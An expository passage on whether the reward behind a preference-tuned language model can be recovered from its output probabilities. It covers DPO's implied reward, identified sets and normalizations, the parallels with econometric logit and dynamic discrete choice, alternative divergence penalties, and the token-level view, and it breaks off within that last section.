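# Can the reward behind a preference-tuned language model be identified from its behavior?

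## What is being identified, and from what

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. People, or other models standing in for them, compare two replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers turn many such comparisons into a numerical reward, then adjust the model until its replies score well. An outsider using the finished model sees only prompts and replies. The identification problem is whether those replies, however many, would be enough to work out the reward behind them.

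The problem is much older than language models. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of demand on what consumers reveal by buying. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces another line of work back to the engineer Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the cost it minimizes. That line continues with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who pointed out in 1998 that such problems have no unique answer, and with an early algorithm that he and Andrew Ng published in 2000. The field is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it studies how to infer a reward from behavior assumed to be optimal, or nearly so, for that reward.

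Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that training on human comparisons has become the predominant way of aligning large language models. People outside the developing company usually have access to the model but not to the comparisons or the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the difficulty of identifying rewards from demonstrations as one reason to ask people for feedback instead. Anyone who tries to infer the reward from a tuned model's behavior is again working from demonstrations, which now come from the model.

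### From comparisons to a tuned model

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of one) that could come next in a text, and it produces a reply by drawing one token after another. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability π(y | x) of the whole reply y to the prompt x. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, calls π a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the reply as the action.

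Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual recipe. Developers start from a model that they have already trained on good example replies, the reference policy π_ref. They sample two replies from it for each prompt and ask labelers to choose. Then they fit a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score r(x, y). Labelers supply choices, though, and the reward model has to supply numbers, so the developers need an assumption about how numbers produce choices. A popular one is the Bradley–Terry model:

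P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The log-odds of preferring one reply to the other equal the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the labeler is equally likely to pick either reply. If one reply's reward is higher by 1, the labeler picks it 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88 percent. Rawat notes that economists call this formula the binary logit. The developers choose the reward model's parameters to maximize the probability of the labelers' recorded choices. Only differences in reward affect this fit, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same probabilities as scores of 1 and 0.

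After that the developers set the labelers aside and train the language model against the reward model. They look for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the replies that π gives to them. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the tuned policy's own replies, and it equals zero only when the two policies agree. The number β sets the price of moving. Developers want this penalty because a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text they fitted it on, and because a policy free to chase the score tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring replies. For an observer it has a side effect. A reply may be common because it earns a high reward, or because the reference policy already produced it often,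 and the tuned model's replies alone do not separate the two.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model. At the exact optimum of the objective above, the reward of a reply equals β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the Bradley–Terry formula. That term cancels in the difference between the two replies' rewards, and the developers train the policy directly to make the labelers' choices probable.

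### Four things that go by the name of reward

The DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Whether that is right depends on what "reward" means, since the word can refer to four different things. Suppose a prompt asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The labelers want a correct answer but cannot check every claim, so they tend to mark the longer and more confident reply as better.

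The labelers' utility is how much they valued each reply, and in this example it follows correctness. Nobody observes it directly, and Rafailov and colleagues treat it as a hidden function that generates the comparisons. The training reward is the score that tuning maximized, whether a reward model computed it or, as under DPO, it was implicit in the comparison data. Here it rises with length and confidence because the labelers' marks did. Rawat accordingly describes a learned reward as a proxy, and adds that pooling many labelers' marks already builds in some rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's.

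The implied reward is computed from the finished model as β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), the expression that DPO uses. If training had reached the exact optimum, the implied reward would differ from the training reward only by a constant for each prompt. Suppose instead that the training reward favors long replies and the developers stopped early, when long replies were more common than under the reference policy but less common than at the optimum. The implied reward would then favor length less than the training reward did.

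Finally, the network may internally represent a goal that its choice of words depends on, such as an estimate of how much the reader will approve. This is a claim about mechanism, since two networks could assign the same probability to every reply even if only one of them used such an estimate.

The formula for the implied reward does not justify treating that reward as a model's internal goal, because it can be applied to any two language models that each give every reply some probability. If neither model had been preference-tuned but one had been trained on more newspaper text, the log-ratio would be a "reward" for newspaper style. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a starker case from the study of sequential choice, in which the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities is itself a reward function that fits the behavior perfectly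 and makes it optimal. A perfect fit on its own is therefore no evidence that the decision maker was pursuing the fitted reward. The same applies to a reconstructed reward, a separate function that a researcher fits to a model's behavior. It is an estimate, and the researcher has to say which of the four objects it estimates.

### Identification, estimation and normalization

According to *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a quantity is identified, roughly, if knowing the entire population from which the data come would be enough to determine it. Estimation comes afterwards and deals with the error from having only a finite sample. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949, made the same distinction. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) quotes him on the limits of "inference even from an infinite number of observations".

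Cao and colleagues divide inverse reinforcement learning into estimating the policy from observed actions and inferring the reward from the policy. These steps are unusually easy to separate in language models. When a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can compute the exact probability of a given reply, so that probability doesn't need to be estimated from samples. A chat interface provides only samples, so estimates made through one have sampling error. Any uncertainty about the reward that remains when the probabilities are known exactly is a failure of identification, and more sampling will not reduce it.

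Rawat and Rust describe identification as inverting a map from rewards to policies. A theory of behavior takes a reward, beliefs about consequences and a weight on the future, and returns a policy. The reward is identified if no other reward gives the same policy. Whether a reward is identified therefore always depends on the theory, and Lewbel stresses that this holds even for purely experimental data. When several rewards lead to the same policy, behavior narrows the reward down to an identified set, which contains every reward that would produce exactly the observed behavior under the stated assumptions. This set can still be informative, as in Lewbel's example of a researcher who knows the average share of household budgets spent on food and wants the share spent on clothing. If food takes 30 percent, clothing takes between 0 and 70 percent, and more data on food will not narrow that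 range.

Suppose a café's regular customer buys coffee three times out of four and tea otherwise. If the log-odds of her choices equal differences in utility, as in the Bradley–Terry model, then coffee is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.1 more to her than tea. Her choices determine only this difference, so the set of rewards that fit them includes every pair of utilities in which coffee is about 1.1 above tea, such as 1.1 and 0, 3.1 and 2, or −0.9 and −2.

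A researcher who wants a single answer can set tea to zero and report 1.1 for coffee. This is a normalization, which Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, defines as selecting one representative from each class of equivalent models, a way of labeling the class that adds no identifying information. Readers go wrong when they treat the chosen values as findings. For example, coffee is worth 55 percent more than tea if tea is set to 2, but the percentage is undefined if tea is set to 0. Gao compares this to a day that warms from 1 to 11 degrees Celsius, a rise of 1,000 percent in Celsius, 53 percent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 percent in Kelvin. In preference tuning, according to Rafailov and colleagues, developers have often normalized a reward model's scores by shifting them to average zero for every prompt. A score of zero then means that a response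 is average for its prompt, and that average may be very good or very bad.

Some restrictions that look like normalizations are claims about preferences, and may be false. The customer can also leave without buying anything, which the till doesn't record. Setting the utility of leaving to zero is a convention, but setting the utility of tea to zero as well assumes that she is indifferent between tea and nothing. Rawat and Rust raise the same objection to a standard step in the economics of sequential choice, in which researchers treat the reward of one action as known in every state. They call this assumption "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, the model still fits the observed behavior perfectly, but its predictions can fail when circumstances change.

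### When ambiguity does no harm

Many uses of a reward do not need a unique one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn this into a test: ambiguity is harmless for a given use when every reward in the identified set gives the same answer to that use. Write f(R) for what an observer would see, with unlimited data, if the reward were R, and g(R) for the answer that the use requires. The data suffice when, for every pair of rewards,

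f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, make the corresponding point about single quantities. Pinning down one reward takes a normalization or some other restriction, but a quantity that comes out the same under all compatible rewards is identified without any.

Here are three members of the customer's identified set, with walking out fixed at zero by convention, and the answers they imply to two questions the café's owner might have.

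| Utility of coffee | Utility of tea | Coffee's share of her purchases | Chance that she buys tea when there is no coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 75% | 50% |
| 3.1 | 2 | 75% | 88% |
| −0.9 | −2 | 75% | 12% |

The till data fit every row equally well. An owner who wants to predict the proportion in which the customer will keep buying the two drinks can use any of them. None of them is useful for predicting what she will do when the coffee machine breaks down, since even these few rows give probabilities from 12 to 88 percent. A record of what she did the last time it broke would narrow the set, but moving the zero of the utility scale would not. Whether a reward is identified well enough therefore depends on both the data and the intended use. It also depends on the assumed rule linking utility to choice. If the customer does not follow the log-odds rule, her true utilities may lie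 outside the set, and a prediction could be wrong even if every member of the set agrees on it.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if two rewards produce the same object, nothing computed from that object can distinguish them. Preference tuning is a chain of such computations. The labelers' utility shapes the comparisons, which determine the training reward. The training reward, the reference policy and β together determine the policy that training aims at, and the implied reward is computed from the policy that results. If two different utilities would have led the labelers to the same comparisons, the same training run would have produced the same model in either case, and no analysis of that model's replies can show which utility the labelers had.

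## Recovering a reward from the probabilities of whole replies

An observer can partly recover the training reward from the tuned policy. The calculation is short if we treat a whole reply as a single choice from all possible replies to the prompt. Suppose that training reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective, which real training only approximates, and that the observer can compute any reply's probability under both the tuned policy and the reference policy. The observer can then calculate the difference in reward between two replies to the same prompt, but not the reward of either reply.

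### From the reward to the policy and back

For a single prompt x, the objective is a sum over replies:

Σ π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Since r is the same number as β · log exp(r / β), the bracket equals

−β · log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)) )

The product in the denominator is positive for every reply, as a probability would be, but its values need not add up to 1. Call their sum Z(x):

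Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Dividing the product by Z(x) gives a proper policy,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

and the objective takes the form used in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026):

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x))

Only the second term depends on π, and the penalty in it is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the one optimum.

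In words, tuning multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r / β) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At β = 0.5, one extra unit of reward multiplies a reply's odds against another reply by e², about 7.4. Rawat describes a Bayesian reading of the formula, in which the reference policy is a prior over replies, the factor exp(r / β) is the evidence and the tuned policy is the posterior. An observer who has the prior as well as the posterior can divide it out, and that division leads back to the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

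r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implied reward. The second is constant for a given prompt, and the observer cannot compute it because Z(x) depends on the unknown reward. At the optimum, the KL term in the objective vanishes, so β · log Z(x) is the highest value the penalized objective can reach on that prompt. The probabilities therefore show which replies to a prompt score better than others, but not whether high scores are possible on that prompt.

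The constant drops out when the observer compares two replies to the same prompt. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) expresses the result through each policy's log-odds between the two:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · [log(π*(y₁ | x) / π*(y₂ | x)) − log(π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x))]

The reward gap between two replies is β times the amount by which tuning shifted their log-odds. The observer can compute it from four probabilities, without summing over all possible replies.

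### Three replies

Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies.

| Reply | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Tuned / reference | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.34 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.10 |

At β = 1, the log ratios are the implied rewards. Reply A has the lowest implied reward of the three, but ranking the replies by frequency would put it first because it is still the most likely after tuning. It is common because the reference policy produced it 70 percent of the time, and tuning made it rarer. Reply C has the highest implied reward, although the tuned model gives it less often than A.

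The forward formula confirms the result. Shifting all three rewards up so that A has 0 gives B 0.34 and C 1.44. The factors exp(r) are then 1, 1.4 and 4.2, and multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.7, 0.28 and 0.42. Dividing these products by their sum, 1.4, returns the tuned probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With the unshifted rewards, the products add up to exactly 1, so they already equal the tuned probabilities.

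### The member of the identified set that DPO picks

Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x). They prove in two lemmas that equivalent rewards give the same probabilities for the labelers' choices and the same optimal policy. The proof for the policy generalizes the arithmetic above. Adding f(x) to every reply's reward multiplies every term of the sum by exp(f(x) / β), and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. In the same way, f(x) cancels from the probabilities of the labelers' choices, whether they compare two replies or rank several.

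The lemmas show that the identified set contains at least one whole class of equivalent rewards, and the inversion rules out any other class. If two rewards lead to the same policy, each equals β times the same log ratio, plus its own function of the prompt, so they are equivalent. The identified set is therefore exactly one class when the reference policy and β are known.

DPO can only express rewards of the form β · log(π / π_ref), but this does not exclude any class of rewards. Theorem 1 of the DPO paper shows that every class contains a reward of this form, provided that the reference policy gives every reply a positive probability. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one. If two such rewards in the same class differed by f(x), one policy would equal the other multiplied by exp(f(x) / β). Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the factor has to be 1 and f(x)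 has to be 0. DPO therefore picks the member of the class for which Z(x) = 1. Under this normalization, a reply has an implied reward of zero when tuning left its probability unchanged.

Rawat uses a small example to show how misleading the chosen level can be. An engine has either low or high mileage, and its owner keeps or replaces it. The mileage corresponds to the prompt and the owner's action to the reply. Rawat fixes the true rewards, computes the optimal policy at β = 0.5 and inverts it.

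| Mileage | Action | True reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Within each mileage grade, the inversion recovers the exact difference in reward between keeping and replacing the engine, which is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage. It does not correctly recover how rewards differ between grades. The true reward for keeping the engine is five times as large at low mileage as at high mileage, but the implied reward is smaller at low mileage. The true reward for replacing the engine is the same in both grades, but the implied rewards differ by 0.86.

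This is partly because no probability exceeds 1, so an implied reward can never exceed β · log(1 / π_ref). Rawat's reference policy keeps a low-mileage engine 60 percent of the time, which limits the implied reward for keeping it to 0.26, however much the owner gains. In a language model, the limit is similarly low for any reply that the reference policy already gave most of the time. An auditor who sorted replies to many different prompts by implied reward would find few such replies near the top, even if their training reward was very high.

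### The same inversion in econometrics

The calculation in the first section that put coffee 1.1 above tea was an inversion of the same kind. The log-odds rule behind it has a standard derivation in economics, which goes back to Daniel McFadden's work in the 1970s. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets it out. Each option a has a utility v(a) plus a random term that the chooser knows and the researcher does not. The chooser always takes the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the researcher sees choice probabilities of

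P(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

where the sum runs over all the options b. This is the multinomial logit, the extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, and the researcher can again read utility differences off the observed frequencies.

The probabilities do not determine the level of utility here either. They add up to 1, so one of them is redundant, and Krishnamurthy removes the redundancy by measuring every option against the first. The scale is also undetermined, because doubling every utility and every random term would leave the choices unchanged. Similarly, van der Laan and colleagues set their model's counterpart of β to 1 by convention, because the data do not separate it from the size of the rewards.

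Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, extended the inversion to decisions with later consequences, where the value of an action includes what it makes possible afterwards. *A Simulation Estimator for Dynamic Models of Discrete Choice*, a later article on the method, describes their theorem as a one-to-one mapping between value functions and choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust specify that these values are differences between actions. Econometricians had been solving a full planning problem for every candidate set of parameters, and the theorem let them recover the value differences from observed choices instead. DPO similarly avoids the work of training a separate reward model. Rawat traces DPO directly back to McFadden's logit through these dynamic models.

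The two settings differ in the reference policy. In the notation of the logit, the tuned policy has

v(y) = r(x, y) / β + log π_ref(y | x)

and an economist who applied the usual inversion to the tuned probabilities would recover this sum, with the reference policy's habits counted as part of the utility. The usual inversion is correct when the reference policy is uniform, that is, when it gives every reply the same probability. In the three-reply example a uniform reference would give each reply 1/3, and the log ratios would be 0.41 for A, −0.51 for B and −0.11 for C. Reply A moves from last place to first and C drops below it. The tuned model is the same in both calculations.

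The theory of rational inattention in economics, which studies people who must spend effort to learn about their options, has a formula closer to the reference-weighted one. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) builds on a 2015 result by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which the choice probabilities take a generalized logit form. Each option's factor exp(v / λ), where v is the option's value and λ is the effort required per unit of information, is weighted by how often the person chooses that option on average. These weights result from the person's own optimal plan, so a researcher can estimate them from the same choices. A reference policy, however, is a separate model and can't be recovered from the tuned model's replies.

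### What the observer has to know

The inversion assumes that the reference policy, the value of β, and the form of the penalty are known, and that every reply has positive probability.

Without knowing the reference policy, the observer learns nothing about the reward, not even which of two replies scores higher. For any reward r and any tuned policy π that gives each reply some probability, π is optimal for r if the reference policy is proportional to π(y | x) · exp(−r(x, y) / β). For example, suppose B's reward is 2 higher than A's and C's. At β = 1, a reference policy with probabilities of about 0.60, 0.03 and 0.36 for A, B and C would have led to the same tuned model. To rule out this reward, the observer would need to know the actual reference policy or have some restriction on what it could have been.

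Even people close to the training can be unsure which model should serve as the reference. Rafailov and colleagues trained one of their models on a public set of dialogues whose replies came from a language model they could not identify. They made a reference policy by training an available model on the preferred replies, then applied DPO to it. Recovering the reward therefore requires dividing the tuned model's probabilities by those of this intermediate model. An outsider who divided by the probabilities of the available model before this intermediate training would attribute the training's effects to the reward.

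Developers may also tune a model in several rounds, each starting from the result of the last. Suppose the first round used reward r₁ and penalty β₁, and the second used r₂ and β₂ with the first round's model as its reference. Then the log ratio between the final model and the starting model equals r₁ / β₁ + r₂ / β₂, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Many pairs of rewards have the same weighted sum, so an observer without the intermediate model cannot determine the reward used in each round.

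An observer who doesn't know β loses much less information. They can still recover the ranking of the replies and the relative sizes of the gaps between their rewards, but not the absolute sizes. In the example, C's lead over B is 3.3 times B's lead over A for any β. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At 0.1 the implied rewards of A, B and C are −0.03, 0 and 0.11, and at 0.5 they are −0.17, 0 and 0.55.

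If only the policy matters, these two sets of numbers differ only in their units. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* notes that multiplying the reward and the penalty by the same positive factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The difference matters once someone uses the Bradley–Terry model to infer labelers' choices from the rewards, because that model fixes the unit. For C against A, β = 0.1 implies that labelers choose C 54 percent of the time, and β = 0.5 implies 67 percent. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 5. Over that range, the implied share ranges from 52 to 99.9 percent for the same tuned model.

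The penalty also helps the observer infer the reward. Without it, the optimal policy would put all its probability on the reply with the highest reward. The observer would learn which reply that was, but not how far its reward exceeded the others or how the others ranked. Because the penalty keeps the tuned policy spread out, the amount of probability that each reply gained or lost measures its reward.

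The last requirement is that the reference policy give every reply a positive probability. If it never gives a certain reply, the KL penalty on giving that reply is infinite, so the tuned policy never gives it either, whatever its reward. The tuned policy's behavior then puts no upper or lower bound on that reward. Unmodified language models rarely have this problem, because their final softmax assigns every token a positive probability. But some services cut off unlikely tokens before sampling, so the policy their users interact with gives some replies zero probability.

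Estimating a reply's probability by counting how often it appears works only for very short answers. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so nobody will see it twice by sampling. Access to the probabilities of individual tokens removes this problem. The sample code in the DPO paper computes implied rewards in a single line, as β times the difference between two log probabilities.

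### Another penalty, another reward

The logarithm in the implied reward comes only from the KL penalty. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) replaces that penalty with a general family, the f-divergences. Let u = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference policy's replies, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), has f(u) = u · log u. It is also called the reverse KL divergence, to distinguish it from the forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Reverse KL tends to concentrate a model on a few kinds of reply, which is the paper's reason for considering alternatives.

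At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another must bring no gain. This condition gives

r(x, y) = β · f′(u) + a prompt constant

where f′ is the derivative of f. For reverse KL, f′(u) = log u + 1, and the familiar log ratio returns once the 1 has gone into the constant. For forward KL, f′(u) = −1/u. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical compromise between the two, f′(u) = log(2u / (1 + u)). The table applies all three to the probabilities of the three-reply example, with β = 1 and the reward of B set to zero.

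| Assumed penalty | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Lead of C over B, relative to lead of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | −0.34 | 0 | 1.10 | 3.3 |
| Jensen–Shannon | −0.18 | 0 | 0.41 | 2.2 |
| Forward KL | −0.40 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.7 |

Each row makes the tuned policy exactly optimal under its own penalty, so an observer cannot tell from the fit which penalty the developers used. The rows also differ by more than a scale factor. Changing from reverse to forward KL widens the gap between A and B and narrows the gap between B and C, which no choice of β could do. The ranking is the same in every row because f′ increases with u for all these penalties, so a reply whose probability grew by a larger factor always has the higher reward. An observer who knows the reference policy but not the form of the penalty can therefore rank the replies to a prompt by reward, but cannot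 infer how far apart their rewards are.

Under some penalties, the observer can recover even less about the reward. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) gives the corresponding training loss, with β · f′(u) in place of the log ratio, and lists the divergences for which it holds, including the three in the table. For these three, f′(u) falls without limit as u approaches zero, so a finite reward never drives a reply's probability to zero. Under a penalty based on the squared difference (u − 1)², f′(u) stays finite, and the optimal policy may assign zero probability to several poor replies. The observer can then put an upper bound on their rewards but cannot tell which of them is worst.

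### Why every policy has an implied reward

The earlier "reward" for newspaper style is one case of a general result. If π and π_ref both give every reply a positive probability, we can define r = β · log(π / π_ref) for any positive β. Then π_ref · exp(r / β) equals π, which already adds up to 1, so π is the exact optimum for this reward regardless of where π came from.

*EXACT* (2026), a paper on adapting a model to individual users while it generates text, applies the formula to a model that has had no further training. The second policy is the same base model with an extra instruction in its prompt, and the formula gives the implied reward of the instructed model relative to the uninstructed one. The construction also applies outside language. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the kind of model that generates images by removing noise in steps, defines an implicit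 reward from any policy in the same way.

A model also has an implied reward at every point during DPO training. Before the first update, the model equals the reference policy, so its implied reward is zero for every reply. Each update changes the weights and the implied reward, and the model is exactly optimal for the new reward even if training is going badly. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* likewise notes that, for its own training method, the formula links each policy to a reward but does not show that training maximized any fixed score. The log-probability "reward" that Rawat and Rust use as a warning is also an implied reward, with a uniform reference, β = 1 and a different constant.

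When the reference policy and β are known, the fit is always perfect because there are as many reward gaps to choose as independent probabilities to match. Three replies, for example, have two reward gaps and two independent tuned probabilities, since the third probability follows from the other two. The two counts are equal for any number of replies, so no probability is left over to test the fit.

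Consumer theory is different in this respect. Krishnamurthy presents a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat that gives the exact conditions under which a record of purchases is consistent with maximizing some utility, and a record can fail them. If a shopper buys basket X on a day when basket Y costs less, and buys Y on a day when X costs less, no utility that always increases with quantity accounts for both purchases. A record that passes is therefore some evidence of consistent choice. The test works because prices change what the shopper can afford. For a fixed prompt, the policy always draws from the same list of replies, so there are no choices from a different list that could conflict with these.

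An observer's claim about the reward can be tested only if it is more specific than the claim that a reward exists. Suppose the observer claims that the training reward depended only on the length of a reply. Under the KL penalty, two replies of equal length to the same prompt must then have equal log ratios at the optimum. If tuning doubled the probability of one and halved that of the other, either the claim is false or the model is not the optimum that the formula assumes.

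## Recovering rewards for single tokens and for conversations

A language model chooses its reply one token at a time, and in a conversation it chooses again after the user answers. Training could attach reward to any of these steps. If tuning has made a model more likely to begin with "Sure", the training reward may have favored the word itself or the kind of answer that usually follows it. Both rewards can produce the same tuned policy, in which case an observer cannot tell from the policy which one was used. The policy still determines the difference in total reward between two complete replies to the same prompt. When users or tools respond at random partway through a conversation, an observer can recover only part of that information.

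### Choices with consequences

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the chooser is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with transition probability T(s′ | s, a). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

In the engine example, the mileage is the state, and keeping the engine now leads to a higher mileage next month. An owner may replace a worn engine because replacement is cheap today or because a breakdown next year would be expensive, and the decision looks the same either way.

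Suppose that the chooser pays the KL penalty at every step. Let V(s) be the highest total of future rewards minus penalties, suitably discounted, that the chooser can expect from state s. This is the soft value function. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of where it leads. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

V(s) = β · log Σ π_ref(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / β)

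π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

The second and third lines are the formulas for a single choice, with Q in place of the reward and V in place of β · log Z. The value is "soft" because it takes every action into account, and it approaches the value of the best action as β shrinks to zero. An observer who inverts the policy now obtains Q − V, which mixes the current step's reward with expectations about later steps.

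### One reward for every value function

The first theorem of Cao and colleagues describes exactly how much this mixing hides. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward makes that policy optimal and has v as its soft value function:

r(s, a) = β · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) + v(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

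Cao and colleagues state the theorem for an agent that gets a bonus for random behavior and has no reference policy. Adding β · log π_ref to the reward converts a problem with a reference policy into one of this kind, so the theorem applies there too.

Uniqueness is the easy half of the proof. If v is the value function and π the optimal policy, the three equations above leave only one possible reward, and rearranging them gives the formula. The other half checks that this reward really has v as its value function. Let g(s) be the true soft value minus v(s), divided by β. Substituting the formula into the equation for V gives

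exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a | s) · exp(γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · g(s′))

The right-hand side is an average of exponentials, and each exponent is γ times an average of gaps. If m is the smallest gap in any state and M the largest, every gap must therefore lie between γm and γM. In particular, m ≥ γm and M ≤ γM. Since γ is below 1, m can't be negative and M can't be positive, so every gap is zero.

This argument requires discounting, and developers usually train language models without it. But replies end, and for a process with a last step, Cao and colleagues work backward from the known value at the end. They can again choose every earlier value freely.

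Counting gives the same answer. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function consists of n · k numbers. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n · (k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free numbers, one per state. In the single-choice problem, the only state was the prompt, and the free number was the prompt constant.

Economists had this result almost twenty years earlier. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits it to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who showed in 2002 that choice probabilities in dynamic discrete choice determine utilities only up to such a function of the state. The economists' model extends McFadden's logit over time and keeps its hidden random payoffs. In the machine-learning model, the chooser randomizes on purpose because it receives a bonus for randomness. Kang proves that if the hidden payoffs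 average zero and the scales match, both models lead to the same equations for Q and for the policy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them.

Magnac and Thesmar also gave a way to select a single reward by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. For the engine, the anchor could be replacement. If its reward is set to zero, v is the only unknown in the theorem's formula for that action, and Kang shows that the resulting equation has exactly one solution. That solution determines the rewards of all other actions.

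Kang calls the anchor a normalization, not a restriction. Every identified set contains exactly one reward that is zero at the anchor, so no observed behavior can conflict with this choice. As with the value of tea in the first section, the anchor becomes a factual claim once someone reads the result as the true cost of keeping an engine, or uses it to predict what owners would do under different conditions. According to Rawat and Rust, researchers in dynamic discrete choice prioritize such predictions.

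### Two ways to move reward without changing behavior

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied terms like those in v in 1999, in work on reinforcement learning, under the name of potential shaping. Potential shaping assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from s to s′. This works like an advance on wages, where a worker who receives 50 at the start of a job and 50 less at the end earns the same total and has no reason to work differently. Without discounting, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel when the rewards are summed. Only the first and last potentials remain, and the last is zero by convention. Setting Φ = −v gives the v terms in the theorem of Cao and colleagues, except that the theorem averages over next states.

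Skalse and colleagues let the reward also depend on the next state, R(s, a, s′), which introduces a second ambiguity. Their Theorem 3.3 states that a policy of the kind described above determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution is any change to the reward that preserves, for each state and action, its average over the possible next states. Similarly, a buyer who cares only about the average prize will value a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying 10 or 0 the same as one with equal chances of paying 6 or 4, so ticket sales cannot show which prizes are on offer.

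The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. An observer who only samples behavior learns nothing about states that the process never reaches, and Skalse and colleagues show that the rewards in those states could have any value. For a language model, these include the rewards for answering prompts that nobody sends.

### The token-level account of DPO

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply this theory to text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic, because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text. The process stops at an end-of-reply token, after which the value is zero. They point out that in standard preference tuning, the reward model scores the whole reply, but the training algorithm optimizes the policy token by token.

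Since each token leads to a single next state, redistribution has nothing to act on except transitions that can't happen. Without discounting, the log ratio of a token is

β · log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Adding this up over a reply cancels every intermediate value and leaves the reply's total reward minus V of the prompt. This is the formula for whole replies, with V in place of β · log Z(x). The token level is more ambiguous because every unfinished reply acts as a prompt for its own continuation and has its own unknown constant.

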